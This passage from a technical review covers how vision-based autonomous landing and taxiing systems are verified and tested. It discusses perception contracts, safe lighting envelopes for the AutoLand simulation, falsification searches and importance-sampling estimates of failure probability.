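All these contracts begin with a network's measured errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out and ask what any perception system would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. Their example is the taxiing system built around TaxiNet, in which the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. They divide offset and heading into intervals, so that the controller and the aircraft's motion become a finite diagram of states and transitions. The calculation then has four steps:

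1. Add an error state, which the aircraft enters when it breaks either limit.
2. Work backwards from it. If the aircraft's motion leads from some state to the error and no estimate can intervene in between, mark that state as an error too.
3. Group the states that the same sequence of observations can lead to, and mark a group as an error if any member is one.
4. Delete the error states. The sequences that remain, along with any that the controller and aircraft could never produce, form the assumption.

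Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this assumption is the weakest possible, meaning that the whole system is safe if and only if the perception system satisfies it. Satisfying a perception contract, by contrast, is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since a network can violate its contract and still land the aircraft safely.

The resulting assumptions can tolerate surprisingly large errors. If the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m right of the centreline and points 12 to 35 degrees further right, only a left turn is safe. Three intervals for offset and three for heading give nine possible estimates, and three of them make this controller turn left. One of those three places the aircraft near the centreline, which is wrong by several metres but harmless because the controller still turns left. Engineers can use such assumptions as requirements for a network that doesn't exist yet, and a version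 that refers only to estimates can serve as a monitor in operation.

The analysis doesn't account for how accurate real perception is. It treats every wrong estimate as possible, and testing is still needed to check whether a given network satisfies the assumption, with the same sampling problems as before. Model size is also a problem, because it grows quickly as the intervals get finer. In the coarsest TaxiNet model, the assumption has 7 states and the combined controller and aircraft model has 99. In the finest, which divides offset into 101 intervals and has 303 possible estimates, these grow to 301 and 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop. AutoLand's pipeline estimates five quantities, and dividing each into twenty intervals would give 3.2 million possible estimates.

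## Safe envelopes found in simulated landings

In 2023 the Illinois team ran DaRePC on AutoLand to find the lighting conditions in which the simulated aircraft could land safely. The perception pipeline was working code, but the aircraft model was far simpler. A simulator rendered the view from a camera in the aircraft's nose. U-Net, a network that labels an image pixel by pixel, located the runway's keypoints in that view, and PnP computed a pose from them.

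### The aircraft and its starting box

In the team's flight model, the position changes at each step by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\psi_t\cos\theta_t\,\delta t, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\psi_t\cos\theta_t\,\delta t, \quad z_{t+1} = z_t + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\delta t,$$

where $\psi$ is the heading, $\theta$ the pitch, $v$ the speed and $\delta t$ the length of a step. The aircraft always moves exactly where its nose points, and the controller sets its turn rate, pitch rate and acceleration directly. It has no wings to bank and no engine that responds late. (The published height equation omits the speed. This must be a misprint, because an aircraft obeying it would descend only 12 m during the whole approach.)

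The environment has two parameters. Ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, with a nominal value of 1.0. The angle between the runway and a spotlight representing the sun ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees), with a nominal value of zero. The team ran similar analyses with fog and rain but left them out of the paper for lack of space.

The team tried two sets of starting states, a small box of airspace and a taller one that contains it.

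| | Small box | Tall box |
|---|---|---|
| Length along the track | 10 m | 30 m |
| Width | 10 m | 10 m |
| Height above ground | 118 to 122 m | 100 to 140 m |
| Heading | within 0.06 degrees of the runway's | the same |
| Pitch | within 0.06 degrees of the glide path's | the same |
| Speed | 9.99 to 10.01 m/s | the same |

The small box measures 10 by 10 by 4 m, and the aircraft crosses it in one second. From the touchdown point, about 2,290 m away, the box's 4 m height covers path angles from 2.95 to 3.05 degrees. By comparison, the glide slope beam of an instrument landing system is 1.4 degrees thick, or about 56 m at that distance. Every safe landing that the team proved or simulated for AutoLand in 2023 began inside this box, with the aircraft already lined up almost perfectly.

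### Glare and dim light

Starting from the small box, DaRePC finished after 12 rounds of refinement. The final contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates, above the required 91%, and the reachable set that the team computed from it stayed inside the requirement region throughout the descent. The team then simulated 30 landings from random starting points in the box, with lighting conditions drawn at random from the envelope, and all 30 stayed inside the requirement region.

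DaRePC removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, roughly as expected for a camera. It also removed some conditions within that range, where ambient light was between 0.95 and 1.1, close to nominal, and the sun was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees). The team traced this failure to glare from the spotlight, which at those angles makes the runway too bright for U-Net to find the keypoints.

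At the same sun angles, the pipeline worked reliably even in ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, where it mostly failed at other angles, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

A single rule might explain both pockets. Suppose U-Net needs a total brightness between 0.6 and 1.15, and a sun at 14 to 23 degrees adds about 0.2 to the ambient light. Then ambient light of 0.4 becomes just bright enough and 0.95 becomes just too bright, which is where the two pockets begin. This guess fits a handful of published numbers, but the team did not test it. If it is right, a limit on the runway's brightness in the image would describe the safe conditions better than any limit on the weather.

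Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle cannot describe the safe envelopes, because such limits form a rectangle on the map of lighting conditions. A rectangle that contains both the nominal point (light 1.0, sun 0) and a point in the dim pocket (light 0.5, sun 0.3) must also contain light 0.97 with sun 0.28, which is in the glare. Lowering the maximum sun angle to 0.25 excludes the glare but also the dim pocket. Lowering the maximum ambient light to 0.95 excludes the nominal light, in which the system was supposed to work best.

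Testing each factor separately would also be misleading. An engineer who varied the ambient light with the sun angle fixed at zero would reject dim light and never find the conditions in which it is harmless. One who averaged over all sun angles might miss the glare, because it affects only 0.15 of the 0.7 radians tested, about a fifth of the range. In their survey, Mitra and colleagues describe the result as ranges of ambient light and sun angle that are safe for landing. An operating manual would probably do the same, but the word "ranges" doesn't convey the most useful finding, that the effect of dim light depends on the sun angle.

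The map's blank areas are also not necessarily dangerous, because DaRePC removes lighting conditions without showing that they are unsafe. The team flew ten landings from the small box in random light outside the envelope. Eight left the requirement region and two stayed inside it, so much of the removed lighting is dangerous but some of it would have been fine.

### Failure from the tall box

The tall box has thirty times the volume of the small one, and its heights correspond to path angles from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, all within the thickness of an ordinary glide slope beam. DaRePC could not prove this box safe. After splitting it five times and shrinking the environment eight times, DaRePC returned a counterexample, a part of the box from which every landing should fail. The team flew 30 landings from random starts in that part, and all 30 left the requirement region.

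Bad light does not explain these failures. DaRePC never discards the nominal environment, so the counterexample includes the best light in the experiment. The two boxes have the same width, headings, pitches and speeds, but the tall box also includes aircraft that start too high, too low, or too far forward or back.

Height is the likeliest culprit, and the controller may be as much to blame as the camera. AutoLand sets its pitch rate by the rule

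$$\omega = (\theta_r - \theta) + 0.001\,(z_r - \hat z),$$

where $\theta_r$ and $z_r$ are the pitch and height on the reference path and $\hat z$ is the estimated height. Suppose that every estimate is perfect. Near the reference path at 10 m/s, the height error $e = z_r - z$ then obeys $\ddot e + \dot e + 0.01\,e = 0$, and its slowly decaying part shrinks like $e^{-0.0101t}$. In other words, the error takes about 70 seconds to halve. An aircraft that starts 20 m too high is still about 7 m too high after 100 seconds and 2 m too high at touchdown. If the requirement region narrows faster than that, no camera could save the landing.

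Rerunning the same 30 starts with the true pose in place of the camera's estimate would show how much of the failure comes from the controller. A better network would not help an aircraft whose controller corrects height too slowly, although the counterexample at first suggests a perception problem.

### Heathrow, O'Hare and a racing drone

Li, Ji and colleagues repeated the AutoLand study in 2025 with Lyapunov contracts, which aim to show that the aircraft converges on the reference path. The target was an error below 3.6 m, a figure they take from the FAA. They used two sources of images:

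- **Gazebo**, a robotics simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023.
- **Google Earth** views of Heathrow and Chicago's O'Hare airports, with light from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4.

Their method found a contract and a set of acceptable conditions for each source. They describe these sets as non-convex, meaning a straight line between two acceptable conditions can pass outside the set. Irregular envelopes therefore appeared again under a different controller and a different definition of success. This is some evidence that the shape found in 2023 was not due only to one requirement region, though both studies used a U-Net and PnP, and the Gazebo study covered the same lighting.

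The Google Earth images add the buildings, roads and fields around two real airports, which makes finding the runway a more realistic task. However, the study did not vary the sun angle in those images, and its nominal condition was the brightest one with no snow, so every other condition was darker or snowier. The test therefore could not have found the glare that caused the most surprising failure in 2023.

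In 2025 the camera also had to estimate only the aircraft's three position coordinates, because onboard sensors such as gyroscopes supplied roll, pitch and yaw. In 2023 it had to estimate heading and pitch as well. Real aircraft carry such sensors, so the change is sensible, but it means the two envelopes aren't directly comparable. The 2025 flight model was also simpler in one respect, because the controller set the aircraft's speed directly instead of its acceleration.

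In 2023 the Illinois team also applied DaRePC to a racing drone that flies through a series of gates. The drone's model has 12 state variables, and the simulator builds photorealistic views of the team's laboratory from photographs. The environmental variables were fog and ambient light. Perception was so sensitive to them that the team lowered the target conformance from 90% to 70%. After 23 refinements, DaRePC found a roughly round safe region around clear air and full light, without the pockets that AutoLand had. All 20 simulated flights inside the region were safe, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

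The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about where the drone is and gives more weight to those that match the latest image. The estimate therefore depends on earlier images as well as the current one. A perception contract cannot represent that history, because $M(x)$ depends only on the current state. To work around this, the team sampled along the drone's planned path, where the history would be similar to that of a real flight. A landing system with a Kalman filter, such as Daedalean's, would raise the same difficulty. A contract learned along one glide path would also provide little information about an aircraft that joins the path from the side.

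### What a few dozen simulations can show

Thirty safe landings out of thirty sounds conclusive, but the sample is small. If each landing fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ landings is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

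For $n = 30$ this gives 9.5%, so AutoLand could fail in nearly one landing in ten inside its safe envelope and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test. The table gives the same kind of bound for the other simulations, using the usual binomial calculation where the results were mixed.

| Simulations | Safe | Failed | Failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLand, inside the envelope | 30 | 0 | at most 9.5% |
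| AutoLand, small box, light outside the envelope | 2 | 8 | at least 49% |
| AutoLand, counterexample from the tall box | 0 | 30 | at least 90% |
| Drone, inside the envelope | 20 | 0 | at most 14% |
| Drone, outside the envelope | 1 | 19 | at least 78% |

The simulations are much better at showing that the envelope separates good light from bad. If the envelope had nothing to do with safety, AutoLand's eight failures from the small box would have been equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 landings flown from there. The chance that all eight would fall among the ten landings outside the envelope is $\binom{10}{8}/\binom{40}{8}$, or 45 in about 77 million.

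Showing that the envelope is safe in absolute terms takes far more landings. Bringing the bound on the failure rate below 1% requires 299 landings without a failure, and bringing it below 0.1% requires 2,995. At roughly 1,000 images per landing, 2,995 landings would mean running the pipeline about 3 million times, compared with 40,000 times to learn the contract. The contract is useful in practice because simulation alone requires a great deal of computation long before it can demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demands.

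The bound also applies to the average risk over the whole envelope. If unsafe lighting conditions made up 5% of the envelope, 30 random landings would miss them about a fifth of the time, since $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. The bound would still be correct, but an airport where the evening sun produced those conditions would have a serious problem.

### Why the landings stayed safe

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains perception contracts well by comparing them to a faulty speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit. This guarantee fails if the error is ever larger than 5.

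The safety theorem applies only if every estimate is inside the contract, and AutoLand's estimates did not meet that standard. Of the roughly 30,000 estimates in the 30 safe landings, 29,590 (about 98.6%) were inside and about 410 were outside, or about 14 per landing. This is better than the 92.4% conformance on the original samples because the simulated landings covered a different mix of states. One landing left the computed reachable set, which the theorem rules out for a pipeline that fully conforms, but it stayed within the requirement region.

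So the proof did not establish that these landings would be safe. They were safe because the aircraft and its controller tolerated the bad estimates, and how many they can tolerate depends on how those estimates are spaced. The drone is an even clearer example, since all 20 flights inside the envelope succeeded even though only 72.4% of its samples conformed to the final contract.

AutoLand's own turning rule shows why spacing matters. Let $y$ be the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline, and let $b$ be the error in the estimated offset. Near the centreline at 10 m/s, with the heading and distance estimated correctly, the rule gives

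$$\ddot y = -1.1\,\dot y - (y + b).$$

If $b$ stays constant, the aircraft settles at $y = -b$ within several seconds, so its path is off by the full error. A momentary $b$ has little effect, because the aircraft has barely begun to move when the next good estimate corrects its course. The table compares the two cases and gives the same calculation for height, assuming that the roughly 1,000 estimates are spread evenly over a 230-second approach, about one every quarter of a second.

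| How long the estimate is wrong | Share of the error that reaches the sideways path | Share that reaches the height |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 12% | 0.2% |
| Fourteen frames in a row | 110% | 3% |
| The whole approach | 100%, after a brief overshoot | 90% |

With a 5 m sideways error, fourteen bad frames scattered over the approach would each move the aircraft by about 0.6 m, and each shift would fade before the next. Fourteen in a row would move it by about 5.5 m, even though conformance is 98.6% in both cases. The controller corrects height more slowly, which makes it harder to recover from starting 20 m too high but also reduces the effect of brief errors in estimated height.

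Consecutive frames look nearly the same, so misses (frames outside the contract) tend to come in runs. If misses were independent and made up 1.4% of frames, the chance that fourteen particular frames all miss would be about $10^{-26}$. If instead each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the overall rate could still be 1.4%, but about a quarter of all runs of misses would last fourteen frames or more, since $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$.

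The team's published total of 410 misses doesn't show whether they were spread evenly over the 30 landings or occurred mostly in the one that left the reachable set. The lengths of the runs of consecutive misses would be more informative about safety than the total.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with a simulated self-driving car that followed another vehicle while its perception system sometimes failed to detect that vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, and further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. The controller faces a similar problem in landing, although a missing detection differs from a misplaced runway corner and the 75% figure surely would not carry over.

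*PEM* (2023), another study of driving, adds that no perception metric can easily serve every driving policy, because different driving styles need different qualities of perception. AutoLand has the same problem within a single controller. A three-second run of errors directly affects the aircraft's sideways path but hardly affects its height, so even a limit on how long a run may last would have to differ between the two.

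*The missing link* (2021), also about automated driving, offers a way to include runs of errors in a safety argument. It defines the hazard as a sequence of errors and bounds the probability of that sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. For example, a car might misplace an oncoming vehicle in several frames in a row, get its speed wrong as a result, and turn left in front of it. The formula that links single frames to sequences can differ between conditions. This could matter a great deal for AutoLand, because glare may persist for as long as the aircraft holds its heading, while a flicker in the keypoints may be gone in the next frame.

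Landing engineers can measure this persistence directly. Balduzzi and colleagues did so for Daedalean's runway network when they analysed its pose filter, using the integrated autocorrelation time. This is the number of consecutive frames that carry about as much information as one independent frame. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ frames apart, it equals

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k.$$

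In the example with 90% persistence, $\rho_k$ is about $0.9^k$ and $\tau$ is about 19. AutoLand's 30,000 frames would then be equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, so even the 98.6% figure would be less certain than it looks.

### Wind, speed and the flare

AutoLand flies in still air, and its controller would handle wind poorly. With a steady downdraft of only 0.1 m/s in the height equation, the aircraft would have to hold its nose slightly above the reference pitch to stop sinking below the path, but the controller raises the nose only in response to a height error. The aircraft would therefore sink toward an equilibrium 10 m below the path and be about 9 m too low by the end of the approach, even with perfect perception. Real controllers avoid this by accumulating the error over time and correcting for it. An envelope for a real aircraft would need such a controller, as well as wind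 in the equations.

Wind also changes the camera's view. An aircraft in a crosswind has to point its nose partly into the wind to keep moving straight along the centreline. At AutoLand's speed of 10 m/s, the angle in a 5 m/s crosswind is 30 degrees, which would put the runway at the edge of a 60 degree field of view. For an airliner approaching at 70 m/s in the same wind, the angle is only about 4 degrees, but that is still about seventy times the largest heading offset in AutoLand's starting box.

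The low speed makes other parts of the landing easier too. The approach lasts nearly four minutes. At 70 m/s it would last 33 seconds, and the camera would capture far fewer images at the same frame rate. AutoLand descends at only about 0.5 m/s, so it can fly its 3 degree path straight into the ground without harm. At 70 m/s, an aircraft on the same path would descend at 3.7 m/s, and the pilot or autopilot would have to flare before touchdown. AutoLand has no flare, so its envelope does not cover the last few seconds of a real landing, when the near corners of the runway have already dropped out of the camera's view.

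## Searching for landings that fail

Falsification is the search for a landing that fails, whereas a formal proof aims to show that no landing in a set does. A single failure refutes a claim that the simulated system is safe, whether or not the network conforms to any contract. Valentin and colleagues point out that formal proofs often need strong assumptions and scale poorly to complex systems. A falsification search can treat the camera, network and aircraft as a black box, choosing the inputs and observing the results. Black-box searches were an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

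A directed search differs from ordinary scenario testing, in which engineers choose the conditions beforehand. Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues (2024) tested a camera system this second way in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*. In a detailed simulation, they landed a Boeing 747 at Toulouse many times, with varied starting positions and flight conditions. Such tests show how a system performs in the chosen conditions, but engineers are unlikely to test for a problem they don't suspect, such as glare at a sun angle of 14 degrees.

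*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two require a model of how often each condition occurs.

### Breaking a simulated landing in Michigan

When they wrote *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that had falsified or verified a camera-based landing system for fixed-wing aircraft. Their system landed a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aeroplane, at Ann Arbor airport in the flight simulator X-Plane. Unlike the aircraft in AutoLand, this one had control surfaces and a throttle, and its controller corrected for errors accumulated over time.

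Only the first stage of the perception pipeline used a neural network. The team retrained it on 450 hand-labelled simulator images to draw a box around the runway. A conventional program then matched the boxed area to reference pictures from the ideal approach. The team had marked the runway corners on those pictures by hand, and the program transferred the marks to the new image. Within 20 m of the runway, where the corners drop out of view, the program used the painted aiming-point markings instead. One PnP solver calculated the position and another the orientation.

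The team defined a safe approach by five limits, which apply until the aircraft is 5 m above the ground. The position limits are angles, converted to metres in the table.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | from 2.6 m/s below to 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | 1.5 m/s in either direction |
| Descent rate | from zero to twice the rate of a 3 degree path |
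| Sideways position | within 134 m of the centreline at 800 m from the runway, and 106 m at the threshold |
| Height | 32 to 91 m at 800 m from the runway, and 0 to 39 m at the threshold |

The position limits are very loose. An aircraft could cross the threshold 100 m to the side of the centreline, far off any runway, without breaking them. But the forward speed limit may be too tight. The team checked two real flights, an airliner's arrival in New York and a Cessna flown by one of the authors, and both broke the speed limit. They suspect noisy measurements, and note that the numbers are rough and that pilots don't follow them exactly. A search can only find violations of the limits it is given, so both problems affect how to interpret its counterexamples.

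### How much error the controller tolerated

The team first removed the camera and gave the controller the simulator's true values, with noise added to one of them at a time. A falsification tool called Breach searched for noise, within a set bound, that would make the landing break one of the limits. If five attempts found no violation, the team raised the bound. The table compares the camera system's average errors with the largest bounds at which Breach found no violation.

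| Quantity | Error the controller tolerated | Average camera error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Distance to the runway | 15% of the distance | 4.4 m |
| Height | 16% of the height | 0.69 m |
| Roll | 2 degrees | 0.07 degrees |
| Pitch | 6 degrees | 0.06 degrees |
| Heading | 2.5 degrees | 0.04 degrees |

The margins look comfortable, except for height. At 5 m above the ground, 16% of the height is only 0.8 m, barely more than the camera's average error over the approach. The team therefore also tried measuring height with the barometer, which cut the average error to 3 cm. That error is unrealistically small, because near sea level a pressure error of one hectopascal (about 0.1%) shifts a real barometer's height reading by about 8 m.

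Five attempts are also very few. If random noise within the bound broke a limit 45% of the time, all five attempts would still pass one time in twenty. Breach searches more efficiently than random sampling, but the true tolerances may well be smaller than those in the table. Testing one error at a time is another weakness, because a misplaced runway corner shifts the estimated distance, height and pitch together.

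When the aircraft used the camera again, every landing that began on the glide path stayed within the limits. The team then tried a grid of 441 starting points off the path, with sideways and vertical offsets of up to 10 m each. With true positions, landings stayed within the limits for offsets of −6 to 7 m sideways and −9 to 8 m vertically. With the camera, those ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m. If both regions are treated as rectangles, the camera removed about 40% of the acceptable area. This comparison separates the camera's effect from the controller's, which the AutoLand study did not do for its tall box.

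Most of the failing landings were on the runway. Aircraft that started with a large sideways offset tended to exceed the sideways speed limit, and those that started with a large vertical offset tended to exceed the descent limit, presumably because they corrected their position too briskly. A gentler controller might stay within the limits from the same starting points.

In some more serious failures, the aircraft oscillated so badly that the runway left the camera's view and the camera system had nothing to measure. Testing the network on stored images or the controller with true positions would not have found this failure, because it arises from the feedback loop between them. However, the team tested only in still air and varied only noise and starting position, so they could not have found a lighting problem like AutoLand's glare.

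*A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, University of Illinois, 2023) presents a test bench for an aircraft that navigates by a neural network's pose estimates. The bench simulates whole landings, so engineers can map the conditions in which the system works. Jia argues that complex networks make the closed loop hard to verify, so safe use will need some combination of testing, formal analysis and knowledge of the safe conditions. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) takes a similar view of air taxis that land vertically. It computes reachable sets with a tool called Verse and argues for repeatable tests in realistic simulators.

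### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, because a search that accepts any failure may return a freak event, such as a 50 m error in a single frame. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), chooses a disturbance at each time step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

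AutoLand's turning rule shows what such a search would find. As calculated earlier, the aircraft moves sideways by about 12% of a one-frame error but 110% of an error held for fourteen frames. Suppose the errors in different frames are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Moving the aircraft 2 m sideways then takes either one error of 16.7 m or fourteen errors of 1.8 m each. The penalty for improbability is half the sum of the squared errors, which is 139 for the single large error and 23 for the fourteen small ones. The search would therefore select fourteen small errors in the same direction, which a test that looked only for large errors would miss. If real errors persist from frame to frame, such a run is even more likely.

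*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, usually the most likely or the most severe. Engineers can fix that failure and search again, but they still won't know how much risk remains.

### Why random tests are wasteful

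The obvious way to measure risk is to simulate landings in randomly drawn conditions and count the failures, but this takes a huge number of simulations if failures are rare. Kraïem and colleagues cite a fatal accident rate of 0.05 per million flights for the newest generation of airliners. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 60 million simulated landings without a failure, by the rule used earlier for AutoLand.

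Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability density of condition $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the density that the tester draws from instead. The estimated failure probability from $N$ tests is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

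where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A condition that the tester draws a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose a landing has one random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and fails if the error is above 4 m. The failure probability is 0.0032%, so random testing finds one failure in about 31,600 simulations on average. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 3.2 million simulations.

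Suppose the tester instead draws errors from a normal distribution centred on 4 m. Half the simulations then fail, and each failure is weighted by $w(x) = e^{8-4x}$, so a failure at 4 m counts as 0.00034 of a failure. Reaching the same 10% accuracy takes about 450 simulations, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

The estimate can be far too low if the tester doesn't know where all the failures are. Suppose the landing also fails if the error is below −3.5 m, which makes the true failure probability 0.026%. A tester drawing errors around 4 m would almost never see one below −3.5 m, so the estimate would almost certainly stay near 0.0032%, about eight times too low. Its calculated standard error would still look small. The formula is unbiased in principle, because $q$ is never exactly zero, but that doesn't help in any realistic number of tests. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent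 Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns about sampling distributions that don't cover the failures. Its method is meant to spread the early search more evenly by working in the internal coordinates of a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can be run backwards.

### Learning where the failures are

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tackle this problem by building a map of the failures as they test. The method is a collaboration between Stanford University and Xwing, a company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. It works as follows:

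1. Run a few simulations and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untested points from nearby tests. For each condition $x$, this surrogate model gives a predicted failure score $\hat f(x)$ between 0 and 1 and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$.
2. Choose one new test where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for undiscovered failures.
3. Choose a second test near the predicted boundary between success and failure. The method uses the quantity $\hat f(x)\,(1-\hat f(x))$, which is largest where $\hat f(x) = 0.5$, plus a tenth of the uncertainty.
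4. Draw a third test from inside the predicted failure region, favouring conditions that occur often.
5. Run the three tests on the real system, refit the surrogate, and repeat from step 2.

In steps 2 and 3, the method multiplies each candidate's score by $p(x)^{1/(ct)}$, where $t$ is the round number and $c$ is a constant. Early rounds therefore favor common conditions. As $t$ grows, the exponent falls towards zero, so the method weights rare and common conditions more equally.

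At the end, the surrogate classifies every point on a fine grid as a failure or a success. With $\hat g(x_i) = 1$ for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability is

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}.$$

This is importance sampling with the surrogate in place of the simulator. Because the surrogate needs much less computation, the grid can have 500 by 500 points even though the simulator has run fewer than a thousand times. However, any error in the surrogate's map carries over into the estimate.

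Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 tests, all its estimates were within 1% of the true values. Training the same surrogate on uniformly random tests instead gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%.

They also tried the three rules separately on a problem with two failure regions, with 90 tests each time. Drawing only from predicted failures gave the highest share of failing tests, 71%, but an error of 22% in the estimated probability of failure. Testing only near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the search kept refining one region and neglected the other. Using all three rules together reduced the error to 3.6%. The number of failures a search finds is therefore a poor measure of how well it estimates the risk.

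### A runway detector that misses runways

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from X-Plane. They varied two conditions and counted a test as a failure if the network missed the runway.

| Condition | Range tested | Assumed distribution in use |
|---|---|---|
| Glide slope angle | 1 to 7 degrees | normal, mean 3 degrees, standard deviation 0.5 |
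| Distance to the runway | 0.1 to 4 nautical miles | the half of a normal distribution above zero, with scale 1 nautical mile |

The search ran 999 tests and found 571 failures, in several separate regions of the map. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 tests. Random testing would have found about six failures in 999 attempts, enough for a rough estimate of the probability but far too few to outline the regions.

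The 0.58% is the chance of missing the runway in one image, not of a failed landing. The misses depend on angle and distance, so they are probably concentrated in unusual approaches, where the network might miss the runway for many frames in a row. An ordinary approach might have no misses. The figure also excludes runways detected in the wrong place, which may be more dangerous than misses because, after a miss, the aircraft can at least detect that it has no estimate.

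The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distribution, as Moss and colleagues stress. If a detector failed whenever the glide slope angle was more than 1.5 degrees from 3 degrees, the failure probability would be 0.27% with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. With 0.75 degrees, it would be 4.6% for the same detector, about seventeen times higher. Data from real flights could settle which distribution is right. The map is useful even without those data, because it shows engineers where the network needs more training. Xwing was using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA.

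Landing images also depend on many more than two variables. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different runways, but the number of tests needed would grow quickly. Spread evenly over two variables, 999 tests form a grid of about 32 by 32. Over four variables, they give fewer than six points along each axis, which could miss a failure region as narrow as AutoLand's glare region. A directed search does better than a grid only after it has found part of a failure region.

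### Whole landings and realistic simulators

A whole landing is much harder to sample than a single image, because an error can occur in every frame. The importance weight is a product of one factor per frame. If a tester shifts the error in each of 1,000 independent frames by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a few simulations dominate the estimate.

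Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by making the shift depend on the current state. Their method learned to push a simulated pendulum, which a controller was trying to balance, further in the direction it was already leaning. In 200 runs each, ordinary random sampling found no failures, while their method found failures on both sides. The equivalent for a landing would be to add errors mainly when the aircraft is already near the edge of the requirement region.

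*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a different generator, a diffusion model (the kind used to generate images), to create sequences of observation errors that cause car crashes. It evaluates the generator by what share of its simulations crash, how closely they match the common kinds of crash, and how much of the full variety of crashes they cover. A landing study would also need the last two measures, because engineers would learn little more from a thousand versions of the same glare failure than from one.

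All these methods find failures in simulated landings, which may not occur in real ones. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulator's. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for precision approaches that records the gap between where a runway feature appears in the image and where it should appear given the true pose. Researchers can vary the weather and sensor errors, and the simulator comes with a measure of how closely its scenes resemble real ones.

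That measure compares the general look of scenes, such as coastal or desert airports, at each stage of the approach. It doesn't test whether a network makes the same mistakes on both kinds of image, and Zhu and colleagues don't propose it as a safety threshold. Their aircraft follows a path fixed in advance, so the camera's errors cannot change its course. The simulator could supply realistic errors for a search, but by itself it could not reproduce the Michigan failure, in which the aircraft oscillated until the runway left the camera's view.

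### Failure maps and safe envelopes

A safe envelope marks the conditions in which landing has been proved safe, while a failure map marks those in which failures have been found. Most conditions in the unmarked part of a failure map have never been tested. The two can look alike when drawn on the same axes, but an operator who treated the unmarked part of the map as a safe envelope would be relying on the surrogate's prediction that no failures occur between the test points. This prediction is especially doubtful near the edges, because the Michigan team found that the camera blurred the boundary between starting points that worked and ones that failed.

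DaRePC's counterexample is a whole set of starting states from which every landing that conforms to the contract must fail, while a falsifier's is one landing that did fail. The single landing is narrower evidence but easier to trust and use. Engineers can replay it frame by frame and see whether the network or the controller went wrong first. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because the search may have been too short or in the wrong places.

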